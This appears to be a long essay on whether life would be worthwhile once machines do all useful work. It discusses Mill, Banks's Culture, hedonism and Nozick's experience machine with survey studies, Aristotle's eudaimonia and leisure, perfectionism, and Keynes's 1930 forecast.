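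He is right about the lunches and the bathrooms, but in both cases somebody else was left worse off. A friend had less money because of the pizza, and if one student skipped his turn, another had to scrub for longer. If machines that felt nothing cleaned the bathrooms, a student who stayed in bed would leave nobody worse off, and it would be strange for the others to beat him up.

The objection would apply again if the pleasant life did burden somebody. The machines might be conscious and hate the work, or a few human engineers might have to keep them running while everyone else played golf. The golfers would then owe them something, and taking turns at the work might be fairer than just being grateful. People may also owe something to the earlier generations who built the machines, though they can't give them anything in return and could only look after what they were given.

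Even where the free-rider objection succeeds, it shows that a person has been unfair, not that her life lacks value. Some people are born so severely disabled that they will never do a share of the work, but their families don't think their enjoyment of music or company needs to be justified.

The newsletter's author also makes the much broader claim that the only valuable things in life are those people earn. His example of a computer game ruined by cheat codes does suggest that some pleasures depend on effort. But a baby hasn't earned her parents' love, and it is among the best things she has.

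### Mill's question

The philosopher John Stuart Mill asked himself something like Yudkowsky's question in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty. According to his *Autobiography*, his one object in life since reading Jeremy Bentham at fifteen had been to reform the world, and his happiness had come from the thought that he was always getting nearer to it. Then, in a low mood, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes he wanted in laws and opinions happened that instant. He realized that he wouldn't. The end no longer attracted him, so he could take no interest in the means, and he felt he had nothing left to live for.

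Mill's answer is weak evidence that achieving all our good works would leave us with nothing to enjoy. He was already depressed when he asked himself the question, and a depressed person may expect no joy from anything. A more cheerful reformer might have answered yes. Mill also blamed his education, which had trained him to analyze his feelings until they wore away.

He then wondered whether the pleasures of life would still be pleasures if reformers succeeded and everyone was free and physically comfortable, with no more struggle or privation to sustain them. He felt that he would remain dejected unless he found some better hope for human beings in general. In 1828 he found it in Wordsworth's poems, from which he learned that people could take lasting pleasure in nature, feeling and quiet thought. These pleasures did not depend on struggle, everyone could share them, and they would grow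 richer as people's circumstances improved.

Mill couldn't care about making people free and comfortable until he could imagine something worth doing with freedom and comfort. He hadn't decided that good works were pointless, since he went on working for reform for the rest of his life.

Mill's case only partly supports Yudkowsky, though. Mill had just discovered that usefulness wasn't enough for him, but he began to recover by reading about a boy who became useful to his family. This first relief came before he read Wordsworth, from a scene in the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel. Marmontel's father has died, and the boy suddenly feels that he will be everything to his family and take the place of all they have lost. Mill wept, and from then on his burden grew lighter.

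### Causes that make people feel better

Mill concluded that people are happy only if they fix their minds on something other than their own happiness, such as the good of others or an art or pursuit they follow for its own sake. This creates a difficulty for anyone who takes up good works in order to be happy. Yudkowsky dislikes the advice that unhappy people should choose a cause to suit their personality, as they might choose drapes for the living room. He accepts that people with a purpose in life report being happier. But he supposes that believing in the cause is enough to have this effect, and that they would be just as happy if it did no good, or did harm. People who took up a cause to be happy would then have a reason not to look too closely at its results.

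He thinks that people acquire a real purpose by noticing something outside themselves, such as how many people die of old age each day, and wanting to do something about it. That may be too strict about how a purpose has to begin. A lonely man might join a mountain rescue team for the company and, after a winter of searches, care far more about finding the climbers. His original motive doesn't spoil the later one, though it would be a problem if he never stopped treating the climbers as a cure for loneliness.

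Yudkowsky also doubts that the end of urgent problems would leave people with only themselves to care about. They would still have friends and family, and ideals such as truth, art and freedom. They would lose the problems that are so pressing that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine solves them.

In Banks's essay, the Culture's citizens need Contact so that they can feel useful, but they could feel just as useful if Contact sent home invented reports. Banks seems to have seen this danger, because he told Roberts that from the beginning the Culture had to be able to prove, with statistics, that it was generally doing the right thing. The statistics protect the people Contact means to help, as long as the citizens are willing to believe bad news.

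### Does the Culture need people to save?

The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins*, argues that Contact is the only source of meaning for many of the Culture's inhabitants. Most people now get their sense of achievement from work, he says, and when work disappears everything becomes a hobby. Hobbies are fun, but they can't give a life meaning because they are optional and nothing would change if someone stopped. People who can choose their sex, looks and skills at will also have nothing fixed on which to base the choice. One way out is to decide that freedom itself is what matters and to carry it to others. The citizens believe they are simply doing the right thing, but Heath thinks an outsider would see them turning every society they meet into a copy of their own. He concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself.

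Contact's human agents fail Heath's test for meaning, because if they stopped, the Minds would carry on and very little would change. But some hobbies pass it. If one of the four musicians quit, the other three would lose their quartet and some of their pleasure in the morning.

Heath's conclusion also confuses how a way of life spreads with what it is worth. A soup recipe survives because each generation teaches it to the next, but people make the soup to eat it. If Contact really were the Culture's only source of meaning, though, each converted society would have to find its meaning in converting another, and the last one would have none.

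The critic Alan Jacobs (2009), in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, is more worried about the people whom the good works affect. He compares Special Circumstances to the closet in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a perfect city depends on keeping one child in misery. He suggests that the child's suffering may give the citizens' contentment its meaning by contrast. He concludes that "Utopia requires enemies" and that a society without struggles of its own will always have to find them elsewhere.

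The comparison is unfair in one way, since the people of Omelas keep the child locked up, while the Culture usually finds suffering that already exists. But people who need someone to help are poor judges of who needs help. In the novel *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly encourages reform among the Chelgrians, a species with a rigid caste system, and sets off a civil war that kills billions. Banks said that the Culture at least admitted its mistake and corrected its statistics. Boucher and McAvan (2026) are less forgiving in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, which describes Special Circumstances as violence in the name of non-violence and argues that readers who miss Banks's irony can take it as permission to manipulate people for good ends.

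The Culture's justification for helping others matters when its people learn that their interference is doing harm. If they help because they owe it to others, they can stop and go home to lives that are still worth living. But if interfering is all that makes their lives worthwhile, they have a strong motive to carry on.

*Look to Windward* also contains some evidence against the idea that the Culture's people need enemies. Ziller, a Chelgrian composer, is to give the first performance of a new work on an Orbital. Anyone there can have a perfect simulation of the concert at home, but people want to be in the stadium, which has limited seats. They begin to trade favors for tickets, inviting people they can't stand to dinner and even agreeing to go camping with them. Jacobs takes this to show that scarcity and longing survive in the Culture, and he is probably right, but they survive there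 without war or famine, and nobody has to suffer for them. Ziller himself, in a passage that Boucher and McAvan quote, says that the Culture's people lead lives so hollow that they have to invent imitation terrors, but the people trying to get into his concert, at least, wanted something real.

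## Is enjoyment enough?

The people who agreed to go camping with bores for a seat at Ziller's concert could have experienced a perfect simulation of the concert at home. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, so they would say the seat was worth the trouble only if people enjoyed being in the stadium more than the simulation. They would judge a whole life the same way, so its usefulness, and even its reality, would matter only if they made it more or less enjoyable.

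### The case for hedonism

A woman comes in from a cold walk and gets into a hot bath. If someone asks her why, she can say that it feels lovely, and it would be odd to ask what good that does her. Hedonists think pleasure is the clearest case of something that needs no further reason. Anyone who feels it can tell that it is good, just as anyone with a toothache can tell that pain is bad.

They then ask whether anything else would be worth having without enjoyment. Two friends who took no pleasure in each other's company wouldn't have much of a friendship, and losing a symphony that bored everyone who heard it would matter little. So perhaps friendship and music are good for people only because people enjoy them.

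Hedonists can also argue that nothing is good or bad for people unless it affects their experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of winning a Nobel Prize, which on this view makes a life better only through its effects on the winner's mind, such as the pleasure it causes. A winner who died without hearing the news would therefore not benefit from the prize.

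If hedonists are right, a post-instrumental world could be well worth living in. It wouldn't matter whether people spent their time composing or lying in the sun, provided they enjoyed it equally, went on enjoying it, and didn't make anyone else miserable. If feeling useless made some of them unhappy, anything that made them happy again would solve the problem.

The argument from friendship and music is weaker than it looks, because even if these things are no good to people who don't enjoy them, the enjoyment may not be all the good in them. The argument about experience also has a consequence that many people reject. Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who is happy because he thinks that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. If he never finds out, a hedonist has to say that his life goes just as well for him as it would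 if their love and respect were real.

### Feeling pleasure and enjoying something

People use the word "pleasure" for a sensation, like the warmth of a bath, and also for an attitude, such as enjoying something or being pleased about it. Either can occur without the other. A man may enjoy a long walk in the rain although his feet are wet and his legs ache. A woman on a diet may taste something delicious and not enjoy it because she is cross with herself for breaking the diet.

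If only the sensation matters, people could skip the bath and the chocolate and stimulate their brains directly. Futurists call this "wireheading". *Fun Theory* objects that people who chose it would feel bliss forever but pursue no other experience, and so lose nearly everything else they value. A hedonist who thinks of pleasure as a sensation can reply that these people would lose only some slower ways of getting pleasure.

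If the attitude is what matters, the wire may not be enough, because people have to enjoy something. But what they enjoy needn't be real. Kagan's businessman takes pleasure in being loved, though nobody loves him. The philosopher Fred Feldman describes a version of hedonism that adjusts the value of such pleasures for truth, so that pleasure in a real friend can count for more than pleasure in a false one. This version fits what most people think about the businessman, but it lets truth affect how good a life is, which many critics of hedonism already wanted.

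Hardly anyone seems attracted to a society of wireheads. In a 2021 study described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Inglis asked people at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that gave a constant, heroin-like high and no other experience. Only 5.3% said this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Some of the others may have found the idea disgusting, or thought it would be boring, which the description rules out. The question also combines what would be good for the people on the machines with what humanity ought to do, so the answers are not purely about welfare.

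### Mill's higher pleasures

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill defended hedonism against critics who called it a doctrine fit for pigs. He replied that it was the critics who insulted human beings, by assuming that people could enjoy only what pigs enjoy. He thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that we can compare two pleasures by asking people who know both. If nearly all of them prefer one, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure. He expected them to choose the pleasures of thought, feeling and imagination, even at the cost of more discontent.

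The standard objection is that Mill has to give up either his distinction between higher and lower pleasures or his hedonism. Suppose a woman would not trade her evenings of string quartets for any number of hot baths. If she prefers the quartets because she enjoys them more, the difference is only one of quantity. But if she doesn't enjoy them more, and prefers them because they are nobler or make better use of her mind, something besides pleasure is making her evenings better.

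Mill's defenders can answer that pleasures differ in how they feel as well as in strength, much as two wines with the same alcohol content can differ in flavor. The woman might then prefer the quartets only for the kind of pleasure they give. This answer keeps Mill a hedonist, but it is hard to believe that her preference has nothing to do with what she is listening to. It also gives her no reason to insist on a real quartet. If a machine could produce exactly the feeling of following a fugue, or of having written one, Mill's judges would presumably rank that feeling just as high.

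### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described an "experience machine" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Its users float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and it seems to them that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. In this version they choose two years of experiences at a time, but in *The Examined Life* (1989) they choose for the rest of their lives. In both versions, users don't know they are in a machine, and everyone else may use one too, so no one needs to stay out to help others. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things, not merely have the experience of doing them.

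Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, state the second and third steps of the argument against hedonism much as they appear here:

1. If only pleasure is good for people in itself, then a machine that gives them more pleasure gives them a better life.
2. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they would rather live in reality.
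3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that living in reality is good for people in itself.
5. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people in itself.

Moore reached a similar conclusion about his illusory companions using his own judgment. Put this way, Nozick's argument depends partly on what other people would choose, and researchers have been asking people about this for the last twenty years.

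### Would people leave the machine?

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard, a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, published a study that reversed Nozick's question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in a machine by mistake. In the wording that *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, an official apologizes, explains that the place was meant for someone else, and lets them choose between going back to their real life and staying connected with all memory of the conversation erased.

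Only 24 students received each version of the story. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when they were given no details about their real lives. Only 13% chose it when they learned that they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50% when they learned that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, could also explain why people refuse to enter Nozick's machine.

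Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias from both sides. He gave one of seven stories to each student in four first-year philosophy and marketing classes. Of the 79 who read Nozick's story, 66 preferred reality, though about a third of these gave reasons that ignored its terms, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Others read about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose between them for good, and the students had to say which was better for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55% chose the machine.

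The share of students choosing the machine was therefore about 40 percentage points higher for Boris than for Nozick's story. *Experience Machine Experiments*, a later set of slides by Weijers (2018), attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to balancing the stranger's past. Only the last change directly addresses status quo bias, though the second may also reduce it, because people are less attached to a stranger's way of life than to their own. So the bias is probably real but accounts for only part of the difference. And 45% of the students still chose reality for Boris, although it would almost certainly be much less enjoyable for him.

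Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that people who chose the machine for Boris need not be hedonists. They may think that both pleasure and reality are good for him, but that he would give up too much pleasure for reality. Rowland therefore rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three said Boris should choose reality.

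The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. It also says that people give up no pleasure by choosing reality in this story, so anyone who isn't completely certain of hedonism should choose it just in case. The first objection doesn't seem very damaging, because Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most said that reality mattered in itself. The second objection is better. The result doesn't show that people would give up much pleasure for reality, and many of them might not. But hedonism is false if reality has any value in itself.

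De Brigard's results are awkward for hedonists too. A hedonist should leave the machine for Monaco if life there is more enjoyable, but half the students said they would stay. They may have been irrationally attached to the familiar. They may also have cared about the particular people and plans in their simulated lives, which would mean they valued something other than pleasure, even if those people and plans were unreal.

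### Is it reality or other people?

People value reality partly because other people are in it. In Weijers's 2018 study, 42% of 140 Americans said that the best thing for them would be to enter a machine where they would meet only simulated people. Another 101 people read the same story with the addition that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in touch again. Of this second group, 68% would enter.

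Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable to people. However, choosing reality in the second story means being left alone, and loneliness is unpleasant, so a hedonist can also explain the change. The study shows that people want company, but not whether they would settle for company that only seemed real.

In *Contact with reality*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that stories about experience machines often leave out whether anyone else in the simulated world is conscious. This matters for De Brigard's argument in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), which appeals to people who find meaning and fulfillment in virtual environments such as Second Life. Most of the neighbors in Second Life are real people at their own computers, so two people who fall in love there have met each other, while a person in Nozick's tank may not have met anyone.

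People also seem more willing to accept artificial pleasure if they can stay in contact with the real world. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, compared the machine with an experience pill that changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Only 29% favored the machine, while 53% favored the pill. But swallowing a pill is also more ordinary than floating in a tank, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from staying in contact with the real world.

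### A hedonist explains the intuition away

Roger Crisp, a hedonist philosopher, accepts that the experience machine raises a serious problem for hedonism. He compares two lives. In one, a woman writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loved. In the other, she has exactly the same experiences in the machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for her, but most people disagree.

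Crisp replies that we can explain why people would value accomplishment even if only enjoyment were good for them. Our ancestors depended on each other's skill at hunting and making things, so groups that admired achievement would have done well. People also tend to enjoy themselves more when they care about something other than enjoyment, as Mill found. Valuing achievement for its own sake might therefore be useful to people even if pleasure is all they gain from achievement. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that the real novelist does some good in the world and the woman in the machine doesn't, so we may be mistaking our moral admiration of the novelist's life for a judgment about her welfare.

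Crisp's explanation would be especially important in a post-instrumental world. If people value achievement only because it used to feed them, they might reasonably stop valuing it once machines provide the food. But a belief can have a useful origin and still be true, as with our ancestors' beliefs about which berries were poisonous. Love of one's children presumably has an evolutionary explanation too, and few parents would conclude from it that a convincing imitation of a child would be good enough. Crisp's explanation gives hedonists a way to resist the intuition that the real novelist's life is better, but someone who still has that intuition after hearing it has no strong reason to change her mind.

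### The pill that feels like discovery

Yudkowsky heard an optimistic version of the hedonist's future before he wrote the Fun Theory essays. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls a talk in which the futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible, but that he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun than scientific work that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take them, and each man was surprised by the other's attitude.

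Stock assumed that a scientist does the work to get the joy, in which case a better source of joy should replace the work, just as an inheritance could replace the ferry clerk's wages. Yudkowsky thinks he values both a real discovery and someone's joy in it. The discovery would lose much of its value to him if nobody enjoyed it, but without a discovery the joy would be about nothing. He thinks the same of many other things people want, so he denies that all human desires come down to a desire for happiness.

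Someone who understands what the pill offers and still refuses it seems to want more than pleasure. A hedonist may suspect that this person refuses only because the thought of being fooled upsets him now, but he knows that the thought would be over in a minute and that the pill offers years of delight. In ordinary life, too, a man who wants his wife to be faithful doesn't usually want a drug that would make him sure of it.

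But this is evidence about what some people want, and others want something different. One reader of the Fun Theory essays complained that Yudkowsky writes as if nobody could care about the pleasure of science or video games apart from the activities themselves. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, who describes himself as a hedonist about his own good, says he would stay in a simulated world with little hesitation because he values truth only for its usefulness.

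The complaint is partly unfair, since the word "Alone" in Yudkowsky's title implies that happiness still matters. But he bases the good future on what people would want on reflection, so he can't easily call this commenter mistaken. If the commenter fully understood what the machine was and still wanted it, life in the machine might be best for him. A critic who thinks that contact with reality is good for everyone could say he is missing something, but she would need an argument that doesn't depend on what he wants. In a world rich enough to build the machines, people could make different choices, as long as those who entered weren't abandoning anyone who needed them.

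### How much happiness would people choose?

If people wanted only pleasure, we might expect them to ask for as much as possible. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, then analyzed answers from 5,650 people in 27. Participants chose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. A score of 100 meant only happiness and no sadness ever on the happiness scale, and continuous pleasure on the pleasure scale.

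People's ideals for themselves mostly averaged between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose complete happiness. In the second survey, the averages ranged from about 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. They were lower where Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism had been the main influence (72, against 78 elsewhere). The researchers had predicted this because these traditions tend to treat good and bad experiences as belonging together.

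The researchers also asked how long people would like to live. In the first survey, the median answer was 90 years if they aged normally and 120 if a magic pill kept them young, and only 29% of those offered the pill wanted to live forever. In the second, the median with the pill was 100 years in several Asian countries but 500 in Peru and Spain.

The answers don't show that people would turn down more enjoyment. Someone might choose 80 on the happiness scale because she wants to be able to grieve when her mother dies. That suggests she wants her feelings to fit what happens to her, which counts against hedonism. But she might instead think, like Orwell, that nobody can enjoy happiness without some sadness for contrast. A hedonist could choose 80 for that reason too, because the sadness would be a means to more enjoyment. The lifespan answers have a similar problem, because the question didn't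 say whether anyone else would get the pill. A man who chose 120 years may have pictured the last forty without his wife or friends.

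## Eudaimonia: activity as its own end

Nozick's point that people want to do things doesn't explain what is good about doing them. Aristotle held that living well consists in doing certain things well. He didn't object to pleasure, but he observed that nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much they enjoyed what children enjoy, and that people would still want to see, remember and know things if these brought no pleasure at all. His word for the highest human good, eudaimonia, is usually translated as "happiness", though it means living and acting well over a whole life rather than feeling cheerful. *Fun Theory* borrows the word, which Aristotle tried to define, and stresses that eudaimonia is complicated.

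### The function argument

Calling happiness the highest good is a platitude, Aristotle admits, until someone explains what happiness is. His explanation begins with the idea of a function, the activity characteristic of a thing:

1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well, as a good flute player plays the flute well.
2. Human beings have a function, just as carpenters, eyes and feet do.
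3. It must be peculiar to them. This rules out growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share.
4. What remains is the activity of reason.
5. To perform an activity well is to perform it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue.
6. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, and with the best and most complete virtue if there are several.

He adds that this takes a complete life, because one swallow does not make a summer.

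Aristotle's human function is a way of living, though the word "function" may suggest that people exist to be useful to somebody. A function need not yield a product, as flute playing shows. If the argument works, a woman could live well in a world where nobody needed anything from her, but she would still have to do something. Aristotle points out that a person could have every virtue and sleep through life, and nobody would call that person happy. The midwife's granddaughter knows how to deliver babies but never delivers one. Her skill may have some final value, but she isn't living well merely by having it.

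The claim that human beings have a function is the weakest part of the argument. Carpenters have one because people want tables, and eyes have one because animals need to see. It doesn't follow that a person has one, any more than a busload of people has a job because each passenger does. Nor is an activity good because only human beings do it, since only human beings forge banknotes.

Aristotle can't have meant strictly that only humans reason, because he thought the gods reasoned too, and better than people do. He still considered reason the human function, so on his view it would remain so in a post-instrumental world where machines reason better than people.

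### Building a house and looking at one

Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, gives a test for telling two kinds of doing apart. Someone who is looking at a house has already seen it, and someone who is thinking has already thought. But a man who is building a house hasn't built it yet, and once he has built it he is no longer building. Building is a process, complete only when it reaches its goal, and so are learning, losing weight and recovering from an illness. Seeing, understanding and living well are activities, complete at every moment. (M. F. Burnyeat argued that Aristotle wrote this passage but that it doesn't belong where it now stands. *Being as Activity* defends its place, and the distinction is the same either way.)

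The malaria researcher's whole life was a process in this sense, so her success ended that process. Aristotle argues that living well is not a process, because a process has to stop at some point, as losing weight does, while people who live well go on living well. Anyone who fears that humanity will run out of things to do may be thinking only of processes.

However, few of the things people enjoy are purely activities in the way looking is. The woman who practices music with her friends is learning a piece, and Aristotle lists learning as a process. He lists walking too, though a person out for a stroll needn't be going anywhere. It seems the same morning of practice can be both a process and an activity. The woman hasn't learned the piece yet, but at every moment she is playing and has played. A bricklayer likewise uses his skill all day, and if machines built all the houses anyone needed,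 he could go on laying bricks because he liked it.

Suppose a machine cleared away a bricklayer's wall every night because there was nowhere to put it. He would soon find it hard to care whether the bricks were level, and without that care he would hardly be using his skill. Many activities are good partly because the person is trying to achieve something, so people who live for activities still need goals, even if nobody else needs the results.

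### Pleasure as the bloom on an activity

Aristotle thought an activity and its pleasure were too closely connected for the activity to be a means to the pleasure. A hedonist, by contrast, might say that the woman plays for the pleasure of it, which would make playing a means. In Aristotle's account, pleasure arises when a sense or a mind in good condition is at work on a fine object, as when someone with a good ear listens to good singing. Pleasure completes the activity, he says, as the bloom of youth completes people in their prime. It also differs from one activity to another. People who enjoy geometry get better at it, whereas pleasure from another source hinders them. For example, a flute lover can't follow an argument if he overhears a flute, and theater audiences eat the most sweets when the actors are bad.

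This gives Yudkowsky another answer to Greg Stock's pill for the joy of discovery. On Aristotle's view, nobody can have the musician's pleasure without being musical, so the pill would provide some other pleasure, which might even distract a scientist from her work. But Aristotle also believed that pleasure never arises without activity, and direct brain stimulation might show he was wrong. A hedonist could then say that people had needed the activity only because it caused the pleasure. Aristotle would have to rely on his claim that people want to see and know things whether or not pleasure follows.

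He also tried to explain why new things delight people more than familiar ones. He thought the mind works hard on something new at first, and that the pleasure fades as attention slackens. If he is right, a reason to pay attention to driving may help the owner of a month-old sports car more than a better car would.

### What the gods do all day

Aristotle denies that amusement is the end of life, though it looks like a good candidate for how people would spend a life without needs. People choose it for its own sake, and he notes that it tends to harm them, since they neglect their health and property for it. Tyrants fill their leisure with amusement, but he considers them no better judges than boys, who also think the things they prize are the best. He says it would be childish to work and suffer all one's life in order to amuse oneself. In his view, amusement is a form of rest, which people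 need because they can't work continuously, and they rest so that they can be active again.

If amusement were only for rest, people who never worked would need very little of it. But it isn't always rest, since people who aren't tired enjoy it too. And working one's whole life for amusement seems childish largely because of the work, which a man who spends his days on practical jokes in a world without toil doesn't have to do. Aristotle could still say that the man is missing something better, as someone with a child's mind would be.

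Aristotle's gods already live in something like a post-instrumental world. They would look ridiculous making contracts and returning deposits. They face no dangers, so they can't be brave, and they have nobody to give money to. It would be tasteless to praise them for resisting bad appetites, because they have none. Yet everyone supposes that they are alive and active, not asleep forever like Endymion in the Greek myth. Aristotle thinks only contemplation is left for them once doing and making things are ruled out.

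Aristotle uses "contemplation" to mean exercising the mind on truths one already understands. He considers it the happiest human activity because people can sustain it longer than any other, it requires little equipment, and it produces nothing beyond itself. He ranks a life of moral virtue second. He also expects people who know things to pass their time more pleasantly than people who are still inquiring. If so, everyone would benefit from machines that answered every scientific question. Yudkowsky's imagined world is full of people who would disagree and who never discuss science in public.

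The argument moves too quickly to contemplation, because it leaves out friendship, conversation and music, none of which requires danger or poverty. Aristotle partly admits that human beings differ from gods in this respect when he says that a philosopher who lives among other people will also choose to act virtuously towards them.

### Which virtues survive abundance?

Courage would lose more opportunities than any other virtue in a safe and wealthy world, where nobody would hold a bridge against an army or go into a burning house. That wouldn't justify keeping armies and fires. Aristotle says that only a murderous person would turn friends into enemies for the sake of a battle, and he likewise thought just punishment good only because cities can't do without it. People would still need a smaller kind of courage to tell a friend that she drinks too much, or to sit with a dying father, since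 people die even in the Culture.

Generosity with money would be pointless if everyone could have whatever money buys, but time and attention would still be scarce. A woman could give up her Sunday to hear a friend's dull opera, or her seat at Ziller's concert. Justice would have less to do with contracts and debts, but people would still have to keep their promises, credit each other's ideas and decide fairly who plays first violin. Temperance might become harder, because people would have more temptations and no bills or morning shift to restrain them.

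Aristotle thought that people who have everything need justice and temperance most, since good fortune tends to make people insolent. His example was the inhabitants of the Islands of the Blest, the paradise of the Greek poets. He said they would especially need philosophy too, because philosophy is for leisure, while courage and endurance are for business.

So most of the virtues would survive, but mainly in small forms. Whether this is much of a loss depends on how much the size of a deed matters. Aristotle grants that great deeds need more resources, but he thinks that private people of modest means act at least as well as rulers. If he is right, a life of small kindnesses need not be second-rate. He also asks how anyone could recognize a brave or temperate person who never had the chance to act, and in a very safe world people might never learn that they were capable of great courage.

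### Self-working shuttles and slaves

In *Politics*, Aristotle briefly imagined a world of automatic tools. If shuttles could weave by themselves and plectrums could play the lyre, he wrote, craftsmen would not need servants, "nor masters slaves". But he went on to defend slavery, arguing that some people are slaves by nature, although he knew that others called it unjust. He noted that masters who could afford it had stewards to run their households while they occupied themselves with philosophy or politics. In his ideal city, slaves would preferably work the land, and the citizens would have the leisure he thought virtue required.

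Aristotle thought that people work for the sake of leisure, as they make war for the sake of peace. By leisure he meant time for things worth doing for their own sake, not rest or amusement. A person at work is after something he hasn't yet attained. *Aristotle on Work vs. Leisure* adds a useful qualification, that people miss the happiness of leisure only insofar as they are occupied, which would allow a weaver who loves weaving to be partly at leisure. Aristotle's main claim about leisure doesn't depend on slavery, though it is reasonable to suspect that living on other people's labor gave him a motive to rank contemplation above useful work and to say that paid employment degrades the mind. Machines that felt nothing could give everyone the leisure he reserved for citizens, without the injustice.

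Aristotle also asked why children should learn to play music when professionals play it better, much as people now ask why they should learn to do what machines do better. He notes that the kings of Persia listened to others play, and that in the poets Zeus doesn't play the lyre himself. He answers that people who have never played are rarely good judges of playing. Children also need something to keep them busy, and he compares education to a rattle for older children. But he thinks they should stop short of the feats that professionals perform in contests, and may give up playing when they are older.

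Aristotle treats playing mainly as training for listening, so on his view the four friends could stop practicing once they could tell good playing from bad. This seems to overlook his own distinction, because playing, like listening, is complete at every moment.

### Perfectionism and the contented fisherman

Modern perfectionists try to keep Aristotle's conclusion without his theology or his reliance on slavery. In his 1993 book *Perfectionism*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka argued that a good human life develops to a high degree the properties that make people human: their bodily nature, their ability to form well-grounded beliefs, and their ability to form and carry out aims. He dropped the requirement that these properties be unique to humans. On his view, knowledge is better the more it explains, and aims are better the further they reach and the better they fit together. Understanding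 why tides rise is therefore better than memorizing tide tables, and someone who spends ten years writing an opera lives better, in this respect, than someone who follows a new whim every afternoon.

None of this requires poverty or danger, so a perfectionist has less reason to fear abundance than someone who admires courage does. The usual objection to perfectionism is that it ranks lives by a standard that the people living them may not share. Suppose a gifted mathematician gives up mathematics, spends forty years fishing with his brother, and regrets nothing. A perfectionist will probably rank his life below the one he could have had, but the mathematician may reasonably ask why that ranking should matter to him.

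Hurka can reply that he is describing what makes a life good, which he distinguishes from welfare. The fisherman's life may then be going very well for him. This reply is consistent, but it gives the fisherman no self-interested reason to live differently. Aristotle wouldn't have conceded so much. He thought the truly pleasant things are those that good people enjoy, and he compared other people's tastes to a feverish man's. But someone has to decide who the good people are, and Aristotle's judgments don't inspire confidence, since he denied slaves any share in happiness. Ranking lives by the use of reason would also put people with severe cognitive disabilities near the bottom, however happy they were.

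We can keep much of what Aristotle valued and give up the ranking. Few adults would trade their minds for a contented child's, and people who have learned to play or think well seldom want to lose the ability. By Yudkowsky's standard, these preferences are enough to give excellent activity a large place in the good future. But the fisherman could then be right about his own life, if he understood what he was giving up.

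### Keynes's forecast

Aristotle thought that people have to learn how to use leisure. He blamed the lawgivers of Sparta and similar states for training their citizens only for war, so that they lost their edge in peacetime like unused iron. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), feared something similar for everyone. He predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He thought people would meet their material needs, except perhaps the wish to be better off than their neighbors, and then prefer to put their energy into something else. Their permanent problem would be how to use their freedom in order "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

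Keynes dreaded the change, because evolution and habit had fitted people to struggle for a living. He expected a kind of general nervous breakdown, and thought he could already see it in the wives of wealthy men, who had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing more amusing to do. He quoted the epitaph that an old charwoman wrote for herself, in which she looks forward to doing nothing forever and hearing sweet music without having to join in the singing. Keynes thought that life would be tolerable only for those who did join in, and added that few people can sing. (Plenty of people who can't sing enjoy it anyway.)

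Keynes had a low opinion of the "purposive" man, who cares more about the remote results of his actions than the actions themselves. Such a man doesn't love his cat but his cat's kittens, and not the kittens but the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. In Aristotle's terms, he has turned his whole life into a process. Keynes hoped that people would one day value ends above means again, though he thought they would need avarice for another hundred years to become rich enough. He expected them to share out the remaining work then, and thought three hours a day would satisfy most people's need for it.

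Keynes was roughly right about income. The Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse puts real income per person in Switzerland at about six times its 1930 level. But full-time workers there still average around 35 hours a week after allowing for absences and holidays, compared with roughly 47 in 1930. According to *Revisiting Keynes Predictions About Work and Leisure* (2024), full-time workers in rich countries generally average 35 to 42 hours, and most of the decline happened before the last few decades.

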